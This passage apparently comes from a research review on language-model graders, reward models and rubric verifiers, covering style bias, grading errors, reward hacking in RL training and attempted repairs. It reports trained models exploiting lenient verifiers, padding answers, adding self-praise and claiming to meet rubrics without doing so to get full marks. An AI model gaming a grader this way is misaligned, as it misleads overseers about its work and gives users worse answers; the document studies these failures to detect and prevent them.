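The judges in that experiment had no reference answer, so they had to work out for themselves whether each solution was right. A judge that has the answer can compare it with the solution's conclusion, as in the red-herring study of economics problems. Style has little effect on that comparison, but giving partial credit for reasoning still requires judgement.

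A judge with a source text can check an answer against it, but still has to find the relevant part and interpret it correctly. Readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often failed to do this.

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of background material. Judges scored the same ideas with no literature, with the fixed pool of abstracts, or with 50 abstracts retrieved for each idea. The table shows the average results for the four general-purpose judges.

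| Literature supplied | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 54% | 58% |
| Fixed pool | 0.64 | 53% | 55% |
| Retrieved for the idea | 0.32 | 44% | 53% |

Giving judges retrieved papers halved their reaction to style, but they also became worse at recognising substance. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's Style Bias Index fell from 0.49 to 0.20, while its Substance Recognition Rate fell from 76% to 40%. Much of the average drop in style bias came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely recognised better substance with or without the papers.

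Abstracts of related papers did not help judges recognise substance, possibly because they can help show whether an idea is new but seldom reveal flaws in its reasoning. The extra text may also have distracted judges from the idea. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Access to literature did not improve the automated reviewers' performance. Besides OpenReviewer, the researchers tested a reviewer based on the AI Scientist, a system for automating research. It recognised better substance 45% of the time without literature, 17% with the fixed pool and 30% with retrieved abstracts. The reviewers assessed ideas rather than full papers, so the results don't measure how often they would accept an unsound paper with complete methods and data.

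None of these experiments compared how a grader scores the same matched pairs when it has the correct answer, only a source, or neither. A tester could do this with little effort, and the differences would show how much of the grader's reliance on style comes from having no answer or source to check against.

### Errors that style does not explain

A grader that has the correct answer can still grade badly. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had language models, acting as students, write another 224. Experts scored both sets. Four language-model judges received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step. The table shows how often each judge's score was at least two points away from the expert score.

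| Judge | Student solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

An unclear rubric can't explain many of these errors. A second person graded 50 of the student solutions, and their scores matched the first expert's 82% of the time and never differed by two points.

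Mao and colleagues then tested whether the students' untidy writing had caused the grading errors. They took 72 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic unchanged. After this, 88.9% of the scores were still at least two points off, and only 2.8% were exactly right. Because the researchers had selected only misgraded solutions, a few might have been graded more accurately the second time even without a rewrite, so style could account for less than the 11.1% of errors that shrank to less than two points.

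The judges' mistakes on student work came more from how they applied the rubric than from how the work was presented. Of 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers attributed 26 to how seriously the judge treated a mistake, often because it gave partial credit that the rubric did not allow. Another 20 involved too much leniency toward gaps in logic. The remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps, so presentation played some part.

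This is good evidence that style does not explain every grading error. It is weaker evidence about fluent wrong answers, because the rewriting tested whether untidy writing confuses a judge, not whether a judge misses mistakes in polished writing. A judge could be too lenient with students for reasons unrelated to style and still be fooled by a chatbot's polished but wrong answer.

The gap between the two columns also matters for matched pairs, which testers usually have a language model write. In the researchers' analysis, model-written errors fell into tight, predictable groups, while students' errors were more varied. A grader that does well on model-written errors may therefore do worse on human ones. If the grader will mark people's work, the test should include mistakes made by people.

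### When a rewrite changes the content

All these tests depend on a rewrite changing only what the tester meant to change. Ji and colleagues had two people check samples of their restyled ideas without seeing the judges' scores. In a breakdown of six kinds of rewrite, ordinary paraphrases preserved the scientific substance in 97.5% of cases, but versions that combined grand claims, an emphasis on novelty and promises of practical value did so in only 87.5%. The checkers considered the quality unchanged in 82.5% of these combined versions.

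Errors at that rate can create an apparent style bias. Suppose a judge ignores style but changes its score by two points whenever the substance changes. If one rewrite in eight changes the substance, the judge's scores will move by 0.25 points on average, and the tester will wrongly attribute this to style. That is almost as large as the Style Bias Index of 0.31 for Qwen3.5-27B without literature.

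Longer versions are especially difficult to match to the originals in content. The instructions for the verbose ideas called for more detail, which can make an idea more convincing or more feasible. In the GSM8K comparison, a small model expanded the correct solutions from 171 to 477 words, which gave it many chances to introduce a mistake. A reward model would be right to lower the score for such a mistake. Rechecking the final answer would catch some of these mistakes, but not a faulty step that leaves the answer unchanged.

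Testers also need to check the versions that are supposed to be worse. If a rewrite meant to introduce a flaw leaves the argument sound, a grader that gives both versions the same score is correct, but the test will count a failure. Testers can have people check both kinds of rewrite before any grader scores them, discard the pairs that fail and recalculate the results. A style effect that remains among the verified pairs is much harder to attribute to a change in content.

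## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed grader?

The model learns to write the kinds of answers that the grader overrates, including kinds that were rare when the grader was last tested. In several experiments, the training score kept rising while the quality of the answers, as measured by stronger graders, levelled off or fell. A more accurate training grader reduces the problem, but the answers can still get worse if the rubric has few criteria that penalise errors.

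### Why a fixed test can miss what training finds

A fixed test measures how a grader treats answers that already exist. Training keeps producing new answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common, so an error too rare to affect the test can end up affecting most answers. Suppose a grader is accurate except that it gives 1.0 to any answer that ends with a statement that it is complete, while most other answers earn about 0.3. If the model writes such an ending once in 1,000 answers, a test on 1,000 answers will contain about one case, and the grader will look excellent. In the idealised version of RLHF training described earlier, with β = 10, the share of these answers rises from 0.1% to 52%.

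*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in mathematics where a verifier improved on a fixed test but produced a weaker model when used in training. Simple rules for checking final answers often reject correct ones in an unexpected format, so the researchers had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. After fine-tuning, this verifier recognised 62% of the correct answers on the fixed test, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were correct more often. But a model trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original. Some fine-tuned verifiers were also easier to exploit during training, and in later tests empty characters or garbled text fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning.

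*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the average reward can rise while the model gets worse, because the model learns to produce more of the wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of 100, the average reward is 0.70. If training changes this to 45 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.85. Retesting the grader after each round of training helps, but *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that the next round changes what the verifier receives, so a one-time correction stops working.

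A trial training run is also a red-team test. The tester trains a model against the grader and has stronger graders score the same answers, without using their scores in training. If the two sets of scores diverge, the model has probably found a weakness in the grader it was trained against.

### A trial run with a panel of stronger graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A verifier judged whether each criterion held, and the reward was

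$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights mark things an answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for stating the right dose, 3 for advising a follow-up visit and −2 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that states the dose, omits the visit and avoids the drug scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Every weight in the datasets used here was positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the verifier credited.

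The two runs in each subject differed only in the verifier. The weak one was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The reference grades came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models come from three different families, so a quirk of one family is less likely to decide the result. The panel received the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the verifiers.

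Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak verifier agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of judgements and made the opposite mistake in 4.4%.

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training with the weak verifier therefore helped at first, and even the final model met the rubrics better than the original. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong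 verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### The exploitation rate

To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken every 25 training steps. They identified the criteria that the training verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 26, the rate is 26/40, or 65%.

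| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

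The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the total reward is undeserved. The rate can also rise while the number of wrong credits stays the same. If the panel unanimously rejects 26 of 66 new credits, the rate is 39%. If the other 40 then drop to 14 because the model has fewer real improvements left to make, the rate becomes 65% with the same 26 wrong credits. Real gains slowed in the weak-verifier runs, so this may explain part of the rise. A tester should read the exploitation rate alongside the panel's score.

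The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by type of verifier error. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated an implied claim as if it were stated. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the precise claim. For example, one criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to haemodilution. A lenient verifier could credit a fluent sentence about how the blood adapts to support the baby, even though it doesn't make that claim.

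The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the description of each mistake and was told to describe only its logical structure, not its content. The categories based on these descriptions therefore can't show how often a confident tone or a false fact misled the verifier.

### An accurate verifier with an incomplete rubric

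A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out what is wrong with it. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and, separately, without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

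The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their general instructions told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions probably increased their preference for the original model, although many patients would want the same priorities.

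The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean the average sentence became less reliable. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training, and the rating scale is based on the number of errors. An answer with one wrong claim out of 10 would score about 5 for correctness, while an answer with three wrong claims out of 30 would score about 3, even though the error rate is the same. Any single claim in the longer answer is just as likely to be right, but someone who relies on the whole answer has more errors to catch.

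Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this growth. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on absence-based criteria, which require the answer to avoid something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. The imbalance is understandable, since it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. But it means adding a sentence can often raise the score, while an error in that sentence seldom lowers it.

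During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria, by weight, to meeting 42.5%, while its share for absence-based criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Among answers to the same prompt at different points in training, those that met more presence-based criteria were also longer and contained more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with these criteria.

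This evidence is correlational because no run changed only the balance of the rubric. Length, completeness and the number of errors all increased during training, and something else about the training could have caused all three. The trained model's smaller loss of quality on HealthBench, where only 76.1% of the weight is on presence-based criteria, is weaker support than it seems, because the model never trained on the HealthBench rubrics and their balance can't have affected how it writes. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models on rubrics with different weights, or with some criteria repaired or randomly dropped.

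The choice of verifier still mattered. In science, the overall quality rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in that best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training. For each prompt, the model writes 10 answers while it can see the rubric. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with the rubric and without it:

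$$\Delta=\text{average of }\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of answer *o*. If the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means the model already tends to write what it would write if given the rubric.

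The measure depends on the answers written with the rubric staying good throughout training, and they did. When it could see the rubric, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice what any weak-verifier checkpoint scored without it. The model could already produce the right content when told what to include, so much of what it had to learn in training was apparently which content the rubrics rewarded.

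Across the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the verifier's score kept rising until the end or close to it. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's best point would have helped slightly. The panel's score would have been at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below if training had stopped when the training score peaked.

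The gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures how close the model is to satisfying that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, so a developer using it to decide when to stop would have continued training. But the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Ordinary training shows only the judge's total score, not the three parts described earlier (true quality, bias and noise). To separate them, Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge scored the answer normally, a second checked for a chosen feature, and the training reward was the normal score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. If the feature is self-praise, a boastful answer with a normal score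 of 0.4 receives 0.9 and beats a modest one that scores 0.8.

Qwen3-4B was trained on a health task and an instruction-following task, each time with a grader deliberately biased toward one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, and the time this took varied widely. On the health task, exploitation began at about step 68 for blessing phrases, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise.

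Early in training, self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers than in successful ones, so the normal part of the reward discouraged it. Across the six runs, models tended to adopt features sooner when those features were more common in good answers, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. The delay matters when planning a trial run, because one that ended at step 400 would have missed the self-praise problem, the most harmful of the three on the health task. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

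The "normal" score came from a language-model judge with its own biases, so it only approximates true quality. A planted bonus is also more consistent than most natural biases, so real judges may be harder to exploit.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Self-praise also emerged when no one had deliberately rewarded it. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger model wrote example answers to science questions after being shown the rubrics and told to maximise its score. A smaller model learned to imitate these answers and then trained against a language-model judge, Qwen3-32B. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model replied that the derivation was presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A model trained a different way wrote out actual formulas for the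 same prompt and received 0.648.

The researchers examined 4,096 answers from step 600 of training. A search for key phrases flagged 3,082 of them, about three-quarters, for claims that the answer was correct or met the rubric. The same judge model then regraded the flagged answers with new instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The mean score for all 4,096 fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading lowered it to 0.40.

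The same judge produced both scores, so much of the problem lay in how the researchers had asked it to grade. When the judge had to point to the content in an answer, it could often detect that the content was missing. The original scores had also stopped being useful for training. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight sampled answers received full rubric credit, so the rubric score did not distinguish between them.

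Stricter instructions can make a judge too harsh as well as more accurate, and this comparison doesn't rule that out. The model trained the other way kept almost the same score, 0.889 compared with 0.894, but the judge regraded only the 1.7% of its answers that contained the key phrases. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would show whether the new instructions also lowered the scores of sound answers.

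In another run, the larger model's instructions called for complete answers and didn't mention maximising the score. The smaller model then learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" with no explanation, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

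Most people would notice at once that these answers were empty. The model had learned to convince only the judge. In the study by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training because the model argued for them more convincingly. Reading a sample of high-scoring answers would quickly expose empty answers like these, but it would be a much less reliable way to catch a subtle medical error.

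### When the reference graders are also models

The main limitation of these studies is that the reference graders are also language models. If the panel and the training verifier share a weakness, the model can exploit it without their scores diverging. For example, a false but plausible medical claim that all the graders mark as correct would count as an improvement.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each subject. They used macro-F1, which combines a grader's accuracy on criteria that experts passed and on those they failed, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports the conclusion that it was worse. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. The expert comparison therefore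 gives little reason to trust the panel over the strong verifier when they disagree, and some of the strong verifier's exploitation rate of 15 to 28% may reflect mistakes by the panel.

The researchers describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. That holds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. The comparison with experts used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against these verifiers, so it doesn't test the panel on the answers most likely to mislead a grader. Having experts grade a sample of answers from the last checkpoint would address this. Each configuration ran only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary between runs.

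An exact reference removes the problem of shared flaws, but only for tasks that a program can check completely. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features of the situation, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there were only 124,416 possible situations, a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score each explanation for citing them and omitting the rest.

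One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. After training against it, the model received a score of 0.940 from the verifier, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The model trained against the flawed verifier had learned to pad its explanations, citing 7.5 features on average instead of 6.0. Its explanations also became shorter, from 65 words to 57, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

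This experiment supports the idea that rewarding inclusion encourages padding, since the runs started from the same model but used different verifiers. A second verifier that rewarded relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones had a similar effect. But the task is far simpler than answering a medical question, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline in the medical run came from its rubrics.

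Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether an audit before training could predict the damage. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that ignored extras made this error 20.8% of the time. A language-model judge, tested on situations from the training set, made it 9.0% of the time. Training against that judge did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough to train against if it usually ranks answers correctly.

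The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. In the original experiment, the model trained with the verifier that ignored extras scored 0.218 points lower than the model trained on the exact score. In ten repeat runs with different software, and with changes to the model and other settings, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller gaps. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, so the gap for a larger model is unknown, and a developer would still need a trial run to measure it.

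## Can the grader be repaired?

Developers can weaken a known bias in a grader, sometimes without retraining it. But some repairs make the grader penalize useful detail, and others lead the model being trained to exploit a different feature. Retesting the grader on the original matched pairs can miss both problems, so developers also need to check what a model learns from the repaired grader. Rubrics and human raters need different repairs. Developers can look for ways to exploit a rubric before training starts, and raters check facts better when they receive evidence without a verdict.

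### From test to retest

In the mathematics test described earlier, the DeBERTa reward model favoured long solutions. Fein and colleagues repaired it by removing information about length just before the model computes its score.

A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged the hidden states of long right solutions and of short right solutions to the same problems. Because both sets were correct, the difference between the averages mostly reflects length. It gives a direction *p*, which they scaled to length 1. The repair, called mechanistic reward shaping, subtracts the part of each hidden state *h* that lies along this direction:

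$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, length and correctness, and the score is correctness plus half the length. A long wrong answer at (4, 0) scores 2.0 and beats a short right answer at (1, 1), which scores 1.5. Once the repair sets length to zero, the wrong answer scores 0 and the right answer scores 1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a direction for length may also carry useful information.

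The repair narrowed the gap between long and short solutions in the mathematics test. Fein and colleagues then tried it on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, although the direction came only from mathematics. Average accuracy across all five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. This loss of 0.8 points was well below the researchers' chosen limit of 5 points, which was generous.

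In a final retest, the reward models chose the highest-scoring of 64 solutions to each new mathematics problem. The repair almost eliminated the link between length and score, but it raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The repair removes a bad reason for choosing an answer, but it doesn't enable a reward model to judge mathematics if it couldn't before.

The same method made all five reward models penalise expressions of doubt less, but it failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could pick the right answer without the suggestion. The researchers could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

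The strength of the repair also needs testing on each model. In one test, the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether it had chosen the right answer. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

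### Retraining or editing the reward model

Developers can also add matched pairs to a reward model's training comparisons. In some pairs, they label a plain, correct answer the winner over a polished, wrong one. In others, the answers differ only in wording, and developers label each version the winner half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit to an even split is a score difference of zero, so these evenly split pairs push the effect of wording on the score toward zero.

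Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, compared two kinds of retraining with an editing method of their own. One kind mixed ordinary preference data with rewrites that change a single attribute, such as length. The other used RRM, an existing procedure for making reward models more robust. Their own method, BiasReducer, changes only the weights that turn the hidden state into a score. It has three steps:

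1. A small network learns to track named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites.
2. For each attribute, the method finds the direction in which hidden states vary with it. It then chooses how strongly to edit the weights along that direction, while limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data.
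3. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and applies one or more of the edits. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are better.

When the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the hidden state. BiasReducer therefore differs from mechanistic reward shaping mainly in how it chooses the directions and strengths.

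The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. The last column uses the version of BiasReducer that combines several edits.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained on rewrites | Retrained with RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 54.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

Retraining on rewrites helped on average, but it made one of the five models worse on two benchmarks. Both kinds of retraining were baselines here, so a team that focused on them might get better results.

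The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from human votes to cover cases where style conflicts with the preferred answer. The edits removed the reward models' strong tendency to choose the wrong answer, but the repaired models still averaged only about 50%, the same as guessing. Individual models ranged from 40% to 70%.

The researchers found the directions that their network used to represent the attributes, but editing along them to correct the model's scores raised accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on any benchmark. The best attributes to edit also varied between datasets, so a repair chosen for one set of prompts may help little on another.

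### When a repair overshoots

The simplest repair for length bias is to penalize every character. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. An extra 1,000 characters lowers an answer's score by one point, so if two answers would otherwise be evenly matched, the shorter one wins 73% of the time. They also tested local regression, which estimates how scores change with length across many answers and subtracts that trend.

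Their own method, CIRM, works while the reward model is scoring. It finds neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the question. It then holds each one at its median value, so those features affect the score less.

In one example, a long, formatted answer about autumn leaves invents an "autumn hormone", while a short answer correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer higher by 0.016 points. With CIRM, the correct answer led by 0.063. Both leads are tiny, equivalent to preferences of about 50.4% and 51.6%, but best-of-N sampling would pick the false answer with FsfairX and the correct one with CIRM.

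The next table shows the accuracy of FsfairX on RM-Bench after each repair.

| Repair | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Similar style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

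Local regression reversed the bias, so the reward model started to reject many right answers because they were longer or more elaborate. A tester would miss this by looking only at the hardest pairs, where the score rose 30 points, or only at the overall score, which did not change. CIRM avoided this reversal but barely changed the results for FsfairX. On a second reward model, it raised accuracy on the hardest pairs by 1.9 points and lowered it on the easiest by 0.5.

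*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) identifies two possible causes of over-correction. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one will help. Or the feature it targets may be partly useful. An answer can be long because it repeats itself, or because it includes a necessary step or a warning about side effects. A weaker length penalty would still treat padding and useful detail alike.

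Several newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues already had a bias against long answers. Removing the length direction reduced this bias too. Unlike a penalty, the method doesn't depend on the reward model favoring long answers, so it can correct a bias in either direction.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a repair can remove the bias it targets without improving training. Models usually have several ways to raise a flawed reward. If a developer blocks one, training reinforces whichever of the others now raises the reward most. They call this reward bias substitution.

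Suppose the score is correctness plus 0.5 times length plus 0.4 times confidence, and a perfect repair removes the length term.

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Confidence | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and hedged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, long and hedged | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, short and confident | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The short, confident answer now has the highest score, so training will make it more common. If the test pairs compare only the first two answers, they will miss this problem and the repair will look completely successful.

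The argument assumes that the reward model relies on several features correlated with one another and partly related to quality. It also assumes that the developer corrects one feature at a time and checks the result on answers unlike those the trained model will write. These conditions are common. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers.

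Sycophantic answers can also be shorter. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged each of these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or over-correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the repair and the test data the same and change only the chat model to be trained. The test results are then identical, but the outcomes of training differ. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

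To look for substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They did four runs at each of three length-penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
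| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage. The model did not become significantly more sycophantic. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy near their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm.

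The result is weaker evidence that the model lost accuracy because the reward for confidence took over. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and pressure to be brief might have reduced accuracy directly. A further run that also removed the reward for confidence would help separate these explanations. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model was among those that over-correct for length on mathematics, so adding another penalty is not a typical repair.

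Lamparth and colleagues also retested the local regression method on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers to mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

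The proposed solution is to run best-of-N sampling or a short training run with both the original and the repaired reward model, then compare the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two chat models from different families. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed included enough information to rule out substitution, although 12 showed an improvement after training or selection. Even the full procedure cannot rule out a shift to features that nobody measures.

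Liu and colleagues did part of this for BiasReducer. They trained each of two chat models twice, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. Both chat models were less verbose and less sycophantic when trained with the edited version. The quality score rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for one and was almost unchanged for the other. These results are encouraging, but they don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that got worse under the length penalty.

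### Repairing a rubric

In the medical training run described earlier, the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. An obvious repair is to add criteria that penalise errors, but these are hard to write well. A broad criterion such as "Contains no false statements" covers every factual error, but the verifier has to recognise falsehoods without help. A narrow one such as "Does not place Paris in Asia" is easy to check, but it catches only one error that someone anticipated.

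RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*, 2026) red-teams the rubric before training to find missing criteria. An attacking model tries to write an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are still in place. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

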